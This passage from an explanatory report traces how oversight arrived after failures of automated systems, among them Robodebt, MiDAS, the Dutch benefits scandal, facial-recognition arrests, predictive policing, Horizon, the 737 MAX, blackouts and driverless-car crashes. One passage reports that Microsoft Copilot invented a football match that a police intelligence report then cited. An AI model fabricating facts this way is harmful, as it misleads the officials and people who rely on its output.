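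The Dutch warnings came later than those in Australia and concerned the recoveries, not the model. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo saying that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo, which became public only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a critical report on more than 200 families and also recommended compensation, which he had no power to order. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, had power over the recoveries but upheld the all-or-nothing practice for years before reversing its position in October 2019.

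The matter was already a scandal when the Dutch Data Protection Authority, which can order an agency to stop using personal data unlawfully, found in July 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for many of the parents, had pressed the case for years. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL had pursued it since 2018, while two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking ministers for documents. The public had learned about the self-learning model in 2019.

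A parliamentary inquiry followed and published its findings, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. It blamed ministers, the tax authority, the administrative courts, and parliament itself, which had demanded toughness on fraud. The government resigned on 15 January 2021. A second inquiry, which covered fraud policy in general, reported in 2024. Officials at first estimated that the scandal had harmed about 26,000 parents, but the state has since recognised around 40,000 as victims.

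Unlike Australia, the Netherlands then created a public register and a coordinating supervisor for algorithms. The register opened in December 2022 for agencies to describe the algorithms they use, but they could choose what to include. The Data Protection Authority became the supervisor in January 2023, but it gained no new enforcement powers and had to rely on existing privacy law. In its annual report for 2023, the authority concluded that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) described another discriminatory system, which the student finance agency had used to select students for fraud checks. As late as May 2026, a Dutch commission was urging a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of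 discrimination, NL Times reported.

### MiDAS

The 2008 recession left Michigan's unemployment agency short of money, and in 2010 it owed the federal government $3.8 billion (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024). In October 2013, the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to process claims and look for fraud, including in claims dating back to 2007.

When an employer's records did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that people who had returned to work no longer checked. If the claimant didn't respond, the system could find them guilty of fraud without a staff member looking at the case. Claimants and the United Auto Workers union filed a federal lawsuit in April 2015 over these automatic findings and a shortcut much like the Australian one. They alleged that MiDAS spread a person's quarterly wages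 evenly over the weeks of the quarter, so that someone who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March appeared to have been working while claiming.

The consequences were harsher in Michigan than in Australia. Claimants had 30 days to contest a finding, and after that the state could take up to four times the disputed sum from their wages and tax refunds (Michigan Public, 2016). Michigan's penalty was the highest in the country, according to an article in the files of the Maryland General Assembly.

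According to that article, lawyers for the unemployed were the first outsiders to see a pattern. They noticed a huge jump in appeals against fraud findings, saw the findings fail in case after case, and traced many of them to the computer. A local television station, FOX 17 (2016), spent a year reporting on people who faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. In August 2015, state officials were still saying that MiDAS saved money and rooted out fraud, Michigan Public (2015) reported. On 7 August, the agency stopped letting the system decide fraud cases alone.

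In early 2016 Michigan's Auditor General, who checks state agencies for the legislature, found that only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed had been upheld, and that many people had never received notice of theirs. The state later reviewed some of the 53,633 cases that its automated system, MiDAS, had flagged between late 2013 and mid-2015, and found that the system had been wrong 93% of the time, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The 7% that were right nearly matched the 8% upheld on appeal, so the appeals had been a good sample of the findings as a whole, even though innocent people might be expected to appeal more often. The agency already had the results of those appeals in its files.

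The 93% error rate applies only to findings that the computer made on its own, not to all 53,633 cases. The agency has acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations of that kind. Government Technology reported that about 28,000 other findings involved a human at some stage and had a lower but still significant error rate. Bridge Michigan reports that the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims. If that is right, the staff involved in the second group of cases did not protect people very well either.

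The state settled the federal lawsuit in early 2017 and agreed to broad reforms, but getting money for the victims took much longer. Grant Bauserman and others had begun a separate class action in 2015, and Michigan argued that people could not sue it for damages for violating their constitutional rights. The state's Supreme Court rejected that argument in July 2022, and that autumn Michigan agreed to pay $20 million, which would be $1,000 each before legal fees if spread over 20,000 people. The agency has since awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

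### Whose mistake it appeared to be

All three agencies made individuals prove that there had been no mistake or fraud, often with payslips or receipts from years before. Most people asked for such proof can't tell whether a program or their own record-keeping is at fault, and they have no way of knowing that thousands of others are in the same position. Britain's Post Office told sub-postmasters with shortfalls in their accounts that no one else was having the problem. Mason foresaw part of this in 2014, when he advised that averaging might discourage people from using their right to appeal.

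Appeals also hid the fault. Australians and Michiganders who appealed often won, but winning removed only their own debt and left the method in place. Mason had written that Social Services could not let an averaged debt "reach a tribunal", and would have to investigate properly whenever somebody asked for a review. An agency that does this rarely loses a case that would force it to change its method. Dutch parents lost their appeals, and each loss made the next family look guiltier. Legal aid lawyers, a few persistent journalists and, in Michigan, an auditor brought the errors to light because they saw many cases together.

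| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 2015 | 2013, for the risk model | October 2013 |
| First documented warning | 7 November 2014, Mason's advice | March 2017, Palmen's memo | April 2015, the federal lawsuit |
| Visible failure | December 2016 | 2019, when the model became public; or August 2017, the Ombudsman's report | August 2015; or December 2016, the 93% figure |
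| Independent oversight in force | November 2019, the Federal Court's orders; or January 2017, the Ombudsman's inquiry | July 2020, the privacy ruling; or January 2023, the algorithm supervisor | Early 2017, the settlement; or early 2016, the state audit |
| Warning lag, preferred dates | 5 years | 3 years 4 months | Just under 2 years |
| Response lag, preferred dates | 35 months | About 1 year | About 18 months |

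The preferred dates leave out the ombudsmen and the Michigan auditor, who could demand information and recommend changes but not order them. Excluding them matters most for Robodebt, where counting the Ombudsman's inquiry would cut the response lag to about a month. Counting it would be odd, because the inquiry approved of the scheme.

If appeal bodies count as oversight, then oversight came before the failure in all three cases, because tribunals and courts could cancel these debts from the first day. That would refute the claim that oversight comes afterwards. This objection is fairly easy to answer for Australia and Michigan, where the appeal bodies decided whether one person owed one sum and had no duty to ask how the agency had calculated other people's debts. It is harder to answer for the Netherlands, because the Council of State repeatedly considered the all-or-nothing practice itself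 and approved it, despite having full power to end it. If those rulings count as oversight, the Netherlands had oversight years before the scandal, but it did not stop the practice.

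## What brought scrutiny to police algorithms and computer evidence?

More people are involved in a criminal case than in a welfare debt. Before a program's mistake can put someone in jail, a detective has to believe it, and usually a witness, a prosecutor or a judge does too. Any of them could stop the mistake without knowing much about software. They didn't in Detroit, and they mostly failed to during about fifteen years of prosecutions of British sub-postmasters.

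### A false match in Detroit

In October 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The following March, the Michigan State Police ran a still from the store's video through a face search, which compares a picture with a large database and lists the most similar faces. The search wrongly flagged Robert Williams's driving-licence photo as a likely match, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. A detective put the photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the video but had not witnessed the theft. She picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home and held him for about 30 hours.

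The line-up added almost nothing to the evidence. If a program wrongly matches one stranger in a million, a search of 40 million photographs will turn up about 40 strangers who resemble the culprit. A witness who sees one of them next to five men who look less like the culprit will tend to choose him because of the same resemblance that led the program to list him.

Researchers had already published evidence that face recognition programs made more mistakes with some groups. In 2012 a team that included Anil Jain of Michigan State University tested six algorithms on police mugshots and found lower accuracy for Black people, women and young adults. On 19 December 2019 the US standards institute, NIST, reported on 189 algorithms. Many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. The NIST report was published after the search that picked out Williams,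 but three weeks before his arrest.

Detroit had no policy on facial recognition when police ran that search, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit* by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams. The city's civilian Board of Police Commissioners approved a policy in September 2019, after residents had objected to the technology. Officers arrested Williams four months later, still relying on the earlier search. The police department told Michigan Public that it wrote a policy "following the incident", but the board had approved one before the arrest.

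Before Williams, police in New Jersey had arrested Nijeer Parks on a false face recognition match in early 2019, and Detroit police had arrested Michael Oliver on another that July. Neither case was widely known until after Williams's became public in June 2020. Williams knew what had gone wrong because a detective said during questioning that the computer must have made a mistake. A suspect who never hears such a remark has no reason to think police used a face search.

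The June 2024 settlement addresses both problems. Detroit paid $300,000 and agreed, in the ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024), to enforce a new police directive. MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit* reports that officers may not arrest anyone on a match alone, or put a matched person in a line-up without independent evidence linking them to the crime. The city must also train officers and audit past cases. Police and prosecutors must tell defence lawyers when they have used a face search, and a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024).

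The rule on line-ups is probably the most valuable of these. Detroit's earlier policy already barred arrests based solely on a match, yet in February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false match and a photo line-up. Metro Times counts two wrongful arrests under the newer policies, but Oliver's arrest came before the board's vote, so only Woodruff's clearly happened under them.

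The United States has no official tally of wrongful arrests based on false facial recognition matches. In June 2026, Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* counted Robert Dillon's arrest as the fifteenth. In March, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* had put the number at nine or more. Both counts include only cases that came to light. Most of the people arrested have been Black, though Dillon is white.

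### A court that required checks without an arrest

From May 2017 South Wales Police used live facial recognition, in which a camera films a crowd, software compares each face with a watchlist, and an officer reviews any match before acting. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was not on the watchlist, was near the cameras twice in Cardiff. He sued, although nobody had stopped or arrested him, and lost in 2019. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed much of that decision. It held that the rules gave officers too much freedom over where to put the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist, and that the force had broken its legal duty to consider equality because it had never tried to find out whether its software was biased.

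The force relied on a review by one of its officers of 290 alerts, 208 of which were false. He found that 98.5% of the false alerts concerned white people and saw no sign of bias. The Court of Appeal replied that nobody knew the make-up of the crowd, because the system deletes unmatched faces immediately. Only about three of the false alerts concerned people who were not white. Suppose the crowd numbered 100,000. If 10% of them were not white, the software would have wrongly flagged white people at nearly eight times the rate of everyone else. If only 0.5% were not white, it would have wrongly flagged those people at about three times the rate of white people.

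The judges also rejected two other defences. The first was that the manufacturer would not disclose its training data, for commercial reasons. The judges found this understandable but said it did not excuse the force from its own duty. The force also argued that an officer checks each match, and the judges answered that people make mistakes too, particularly when identifying a stranger. Williams's case illustrates this problem.

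Bridges is therefore a counterexample to the claim that checks follow failures, with two qualifications. First, the software had already made many visible errors, though no serious harm had become public. Newspapers reported in 2018 that more than 90% of its matches around the 2017 Champions League final were wrong. Second, the equality duty was a response to an earlier failure. As the judges recounted, Parliament created its forerunner in 2000, after an inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, found institutional racism. The police had failed badly in that case without using an algorithm, but the law that followed was broad enough to cover police software twenty years later.

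The judges declared that South Wales Police had acted unlawfully, but they did not stop the force from using the cameras. Both sides agreed that the declaration was the only remedy needed. The judges also accepted that there was no clear evidence of bias in this particular software.

In February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's cameras in London misidentified Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, as his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. He and the campaigner Silkie Carlo challenged the force's policy, which it had rewritten that September, and lost in April 2026. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court held that the new policy had the clear limits that the Welsh one lacked. The judges refused to admit expert reports on the technology's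 reach and effectiveness because they were judging only whether the policy was lawful. Neither court set a standard for how accurate the software must be.

New legislation is planned but not yet in place. Computer Weekly reports that the Home Office called the existing law "comprehensive" for years, then began calling it a "patchwork" that left police without the confidence to use facial recognition on a much larger scale. The wish to use the technology more therefore seems to be at least as strong a motive for the legislation as any failure. A consultation closed on 12 February 2026. The government had promised a response within twelve weeks but took almost thirty-eight. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force, along with compulsory independent testing for bias.

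On 17 November the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who now oversees police biometrics, welcomed the plan but asked what powers and money the watchdog would have. *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) reports that the government had yet to put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

### Scores for people and places

Predictive policing programs are meant to predict where crime will happen or who will be involved. When a prediction is wrong, police patrol the wrong street or make an extra stop, and it is very hard to trace either one to the program's score.

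The Los Angeles police began two predictive policing programs in 2011. PredPol used ten years of crime records to mark small areas where vehicle crime was likely in the next twelve hours. Operation LASER also chose areas, and it ranked people. An analyst gave a person five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a past arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on their record, plus one point for every "quality police contact" in the previous two years. Each police area was supposed to list its twelve highest scorers as Chronic Offenders for officers to seek out.

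Being on the list could raise a person's score, because officers looked for the people on it and a further contact could add points. A supposed gang member on probation with five recorded contacts had 15 points, as many as a parolee with a violent crime and a handgun arrest. The documents did not define a "quality" contact, though staff said it meant one connected with a gun.

The review of these programs began after a local group asked for it, not after a wrongful arrest or lawsuit. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition published a critical report in May 2018 and called for a review, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*. After a public meeting in July, the city's Board of Police Commissioners ordered its inspector general to investigate, and the department suspended the Chronic Offender list in August.

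*Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, described programs that were disorderly and imprecise. The database held 637 people, 112 of whom had no points at all. Two of the eight areas the investigators visited ignored the point system. Of the people with detailed scores, 44% had at most one arrest for violent crime. LASER also counted the hours that police cars spent in its target zones, but the zones included police buildings, and cars parked there accounted for up to a third of those hours. The PredPol location with the most visits in January 2019 also included a police building.

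Some evidence favoured PredPol. In a randomised trial whose authors included founders of the company, crime was almost twice as likely in the places chosen by the algorithm as in those chosen by analysts. A second study of the trial found no significant change in the share of arrests that involved minorities. But the inspector general could not establish what the program achieved in ordinary use. The police chief ended LASER in April 2019, a month after the review. He dropped PredPol a year later and blamed the pandemic's effect on the budget, although the department got the software free in 2019.

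Chicago's police spent ten years and $3.8 million in federal grants on models that predicted who would shoot somebody or be shot, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Releases Advisory on the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models*. The inspector general found unreliable scores, poorly trained officers and weak controls. The databases covered more than 300,000 people, according to the ACLU of Illinois. A 2016 study by the research organisation RAND had found that people on an early version of the list were no more likely than similar people to be victims of a shooting, but were more likely to be arrested for one.

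The department ended the program in November 2019, as the Chicago Sun-Times' *CPD decommissions 'Strategic Subject List'* (2020) reported, two months before the inspector general published anything. The outside check may have hastened the end, but its findings became public too late to correct the program.

### The match that never took place

West Midlands Police, in England, had an outside ethics committee years before its AI scandal. In October 2025 the force advised that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match in Birmingham, and local officials barred them. The police intelligence report cited trouble at a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the force did not use AI. In January 2026 he corrected himself, saying the false result had come from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose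 AI assistant. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired that month.

The force and the local police commissioner had set up the ethics committee in 2019 to advise on data-science projects, mainly those of the force's own analytics laboratory. Its advice did not bind the chief constable. Nobody would normally ask such a committee to review a question that a staff member typed into an office assistant, so the committee's existence is little evidence of whether ethical review works. It is unclear how much the invented match mattered, because the police inspectorate found other errors in the report and thought the force had looked for evidence to support a decision it already favoured.

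### Horizon

Starting in 1999, the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches across Britain. The sub-postmasters who ran most branches had to pay for any shortfall it showed. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting or fraud in cases involving Horizon data, and the Post Office prosecuted about 700 of them itself. Many defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft, so no court tested the figures in their cases.

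Software errors caused some of the shortfalls. In 2015, for example, a sub-postmaster recorded a transfer of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not move on, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. Her branch then appeared to be missing £24,000. Fujitsu's staff could also alter branch accounts from their own offices, which the Post Office long denied.

English law made such errors hard to expose. Until 2000, a prosecutor who wanted to use a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this impractical for modern systems, and Parliament repealed the requirement. Courts then applied an older presumption that a mechanical instrument is in order unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the defence produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove that the machine worked. But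 the error logs belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu, and sub-postmasters could hardly ask for records of bugs they had not been told about.

The presumption has a decent argument behind it, since most criminal cases now involve phone records, card payments or camera footage, and proving each system sound would be slow and usually pointless. But it suits a speedometer better than a large program, because a faulty speedometer tends to be wrong repeatedly, while a program can be right millions of times and fail on one sequence of keys, as the Therac-25 did.

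Warnings about Horizon accumulated for years. In 2003 an independent computer expert in a dispute over a branch at Cleveleys, Lancashire, concluded that the system was faulty, and the Post Office settled the case privately. In May 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly reported on seven sub-postmasters who blamed the system. The next year a jury convicted Seema Misra, who went to prison while pregnant. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that its main expert witness had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office stopped most prosecutions over the following two years but did not tell the people it had already convicted.

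Alan Bates and 554 others finally proved the fault by suing. On 16 December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause, and had caused, false shortfalls, and that the version used until 2010 was not remotely robust. The ruling led to appeals and to a public inquiry, which in 2021 gained legal powers to compel evidence. But by the end of 2023 courts had overturned fewer than a hundred convictions, because each person had to appeal separately.

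In the first week of January 2024 the broadcaster ITV showed *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a four-part drama. Within days the prime minister promised a law to clear the victims, and on 24 May Parliament passed one that quashed hundreds of convictions at once. The drama told millions of people what a court had established four years earlier, and revealed no new bug. It may not have been the only cause, since the inquiry had been hearing evidence in public since 2022 and an election was due, but neither had produced a bill before January.

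The 2024 Act did not change the presumption about computers. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on the presumption, a step towards changing it.

| Case | First use | First documented warning | Visible failure | Independent oversight in force | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit face search | 2017 | December 2019, the NIST tests | June 2020 | June 2024, the settlement; or September 2019, the board's policy | 4 years; or minus 9 months |
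| Live facial recognition, South Wales | May 2017 | September 2018, expert evidence for Bridges | None | August 2020, the Court of Appeal | No value |
| LASER, Los Angeles | September 2011 | May 2018, the campaigners' report | None | August 2018, the review ordered | No value |
| Chicago risk models | 2013, the pilot list | 2016, the RAND study | None | January 2020, after the program had ended | No value |
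| Horizon | 1999 | 2003, the Cleveleys report | January 2024, the drama; or December 2019, the judgment | December 2019, the judgment; or 2021, the inquiry's legal powers | Minus 4 years; or 18 months |

For Horizon, the warning lag of sixteen years is a better measure of how long the sub-postmasters waited for scrutiny than the gap between visible failure and oversight. On the strict definition, the failure became visible only when its harm was widely known, which points to January 2024. Oversight would then have come four years before the failure, and one of the worst cases on record would count against the claim that checks follow failures. That reading would be perverse, because the sub-postmasters had been losing their money and their liberty for twenty years. The scrutiny came from a lawsuit that 555 people paid for, and the drama later brought redress.

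## What did it take to check aircraft software, power grids and driverless cars?

An airliner crash or a citywide blackout is public knowledge within minutes, and investigators start work almost at once, whereas sub-postmasters needed a lawsuit to show that Horizon was wrong. Aviation also has a regulator that must approve each design before an airline can use it. We would therefore expect aviation, more than any other industry, to catch dangerous software before it killed people.

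### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX entered passenger service in May 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some steep manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Much of what follows comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

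MCAS depended on the angle at which the wings met the oncoming air. If this angle gets too steep, the wings lose lift. The aircraft had a sensor on each side to measure it, but MCAS used only one at a time. When that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in ordinary flight. A pilot could reverse the movement with a switch on the control wheel, but if the false reading continued, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot let go. To stop it permanently, the crew had to cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. After the crashes, Boeing redesigned the software to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagree.

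On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to use the cut-out switches, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft without knowing about the fault or how to stop it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

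### How Boeing's staff came to check Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has let manufacturers' employees do some of its work for more than 50 years. It has too few engineers to check everything, and the manufacturers' engineers know the designs better. Under a scheme that began in 2005, selected Boeing employees approved parts of Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

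The FAA was supposed to review the new and risky parts itself, but it relied on Boeing to say which parts were new. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the Boeing employees representing the FAA agreed.

Boeing also had evidence that pilots might not cope. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2015 an employee with delegated authority asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 an employee with that authority raised the problem of repeated activation. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure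 found no evidence that anyone passed these concerns to the FAA.

In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. Within hours, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash.

An employee of the builder is not an independent overseer, even when the regulator delegates authority to them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated staff who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure". The Transportation Department's inspector general had warned about weaknesses in the delegation scheme since 2011, and later found that the FAA's inspections of it often turned up paperwork errors instead of safety problems.

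### Fifteen more crashes

The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November 2018 and finished a risk analysis on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal. The directive reminded pilots how to deal with a stabiliser that moved by itself, but did not name MCAS. In the analysis, the FAA assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would then respond correctly, but still projected about 15 more fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths if Boeing never fixed the software and the fleet grew to 4,800 aircraft. The committee's staff say the projection covers 30 years, while Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45.

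The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, and the risk until then might have looked tolerable. As a rough calculation, 15.4 crashes among 4,800 aircraft that each fly for 30 years is one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years or so. Some 350 aircraft flying for seven months make about 200 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash before the fix would be about 2%.

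But at the same rate, a crash as early as Lion Air's was very unlikely. The fleet had been in service for 17 months and had reached only about 240 aircraft, so it had flown fewer than 350 aircraft-years. At one crash in 9,400 aircraft-years, the chance of a crash in that time was below 4%. The directive should have left later crews better prepared than Lion Air's, but such an early crash strongly suggested that the assumption about pilots was too optimistic.

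Aerospace America reported that Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the crashes, told Congress the agency had believed the directive was enough. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's safety chief, told the committee's staff that "pilots are part of the system". He said he had not known the details of the risk analysis, and the FAA would not say which of its leaders had known them. In February 2019, he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off".

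Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes. On 10 March 2019 a faulty reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the deaths from the two crashes to 346. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, this crew used the cut-out switches, as the directive instructed, but could not move the stabiliser by hand. The day after the crash, the FAA said it had no data on which to act. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft, and the FAA did the same on 13 March. The grounding lasted 20 months.

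### The 2020 law

A draft FAA review in February 2019 found that Boeing's work on MCAS broke no rules. Enforcing the existing rules would therefore not have been enough, and Congress changed them. The U.S. Congress's *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020) requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. They must also report later design changes and describe such systems in the flight manual. A manufacturer that knowingly withholds this information faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for Boeing.

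The law also limits delegation. For a feature whose failure could be catastrophic, the FAA must review the assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates any finding, unless the task is routine. Since January 2022, it has had to approve each new employee a manufacturer picks for delegated work. The law gave an expert panel access to manufacturers' premises and records. AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"* lists further measures, including penalties for supervisors who pressure delegated staff and more than $75 million over three years for the FAA to hire and keep experts.

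Congress had been loosening the outside check on aircraft software before the crashes, and would probably have continued without them. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) notes that the 2020 law repealed parts of a 2018 act that had directed the FAA to make full use of delegation. The 2018 act became law on 5 October, 24 days before the Lion Air crash, according to the notes to the US Code on CounselStack.

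### Two blackouts and a voluntary council

On 9 November 1965 a relay in Ontario, an automatic switch meant to protect a power line from overload, disconnected its line even though the load was safe. Engineers had set the relay years earlier, when the line carried less power. The load shifted to neighbouring lines and overloaded them, so their relays disconnected them too. Within minutes about 30 million people in Ontario and the north-eastern United States had no electricity, some of them for 13 hours.

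Federal officials proposed a law giving the government power over the grid's reliability. Congress did not pass it, and in 1968 the utilities set up their own council, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The council wrote operating rules that engineers took seriously, but it could not fine a company that ignored them.

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began with an ordinary fault that operators could have contained. Shortly after 2:14 p.m., the alarm software in the Ohio control room of the utility FirstEnergy stopped working without any sign that it had. Two parts of the program had tried to change the same data at once, corrupting it and leaving the alarm process in an endless loop. No new alarms appeared, so operators assumed the grid was healthy. Starting at 3:05, three major lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected. People phoned to report trouble,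 but the operators trusted their screens. Soon after 4 p.m. the failure spread beyond Ohio, and within minutes about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario had lost power.

The regional coordinator that was supposed to watch over FirstEnergy's part of the grid was also without its own monitoring program for much of that afternoon, because an analyst had fixed a data problem and forgotten to switch the automatic updates back on. The alarm program's maker, General Electric, told the website SecurityFocus that the software had run for over three million hours without triggering the bug. Ordinary testing would probably not have found it, but a separate check on whether the alarms were running would have been much easier to build.

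The joint American and Canadian task force that investigated the blackout found that FirstEnergy had violated several of NERC's voluntary rules. Its first recommendation, in April 2004, was to make such rules compulsory.

### Why the rules stayed voluntary for four decades

Voluntary rules lasted partly because they worked fairly well. Until the 1990s most utilities were regional monopolies, and state regulators let them charge customers for precautions such as trimming trees. A careless utility endangered its neighbours, whose engineers sat on the same committees and could put pressure on its managers. Compulsory rules would also have had to cover state, federal and Canadian jurisdictions, and few of those authorities wanted to give up control to a new regulator.

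Competition weakened this voluntary arrangement because companies that had to undercut their rivals had a reason to spend less on precautions that mostly protected other people. After two large blackouts in the western states in the summer of 1996, a panel appointed by NERC, the industry's own council, concluded in 1997 that voluntary compliance would no longer be enough. By then NERC was also asking for regulation.

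Compulsory standards for the power grid took another ten years. The Senate passed a reliability bill in 2000, but the House did not take it up. Congressional leaders then put the measure into much larger energy bills, which stalled over unrelated disputes, including one about who should pay for pollution from a petrol additive. The measure stalled this way again a few months after the 2003 blackout. Congress finally authorised compulsory standards in August 2005, and the first 83 took effect on 18 June 2007, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. NERC still writes the standards, but a federal regulator must now approve them.

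The idea had been ready for six years when the 2003 blackout made it harder for Congress to drop. Even then, the standard that addressed the particular fault did not take effect until April 2018. It required utilities to have a separate warning for when their alarm software fails.

### Uber and the order to report crashes

In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because the company had refused to apply for a permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which required no permit and whose governor welcomed them.

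On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order changes, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision. The program classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the car's path. It also made no allowance for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. When it calculated that a collision was imminent, it held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. The safety driver had been looking at her phone.

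Five days before the collision, Uber manager Robbie Miller had emailed executives to warn that the cars were often in accidents and that some safety drivers were poorly trained. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after Herzberg's death.

Federal action took much longer. On 29 June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. They had to report a serious crash within one day of learning about it and update the report after ten days. By then NHTSA was also investigating several crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, so the order was only partly a response to the Uber crash. NHTSA used its existing power to investigate defects because a new regulation can take years. It has since relaxed some of the reporting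 requirements.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV says the video it saw ended at the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Lawyers hired by Cruise concluded that its staff had meant to play the whole video rather than describe the dragging, but that connection problems interrupted it and nobody mentioned the dragging. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars endangered the public and that Cruise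 had misrepresented their safety. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it admitted filing a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

The collision alone might well have interrupted Cruise's service for a few weeks. Concealing part of it probably did the company more damage, because a regulator that depends on a company's reports cannot supervise that company if it doesn't trust the reports.

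### Waymo on the freeway

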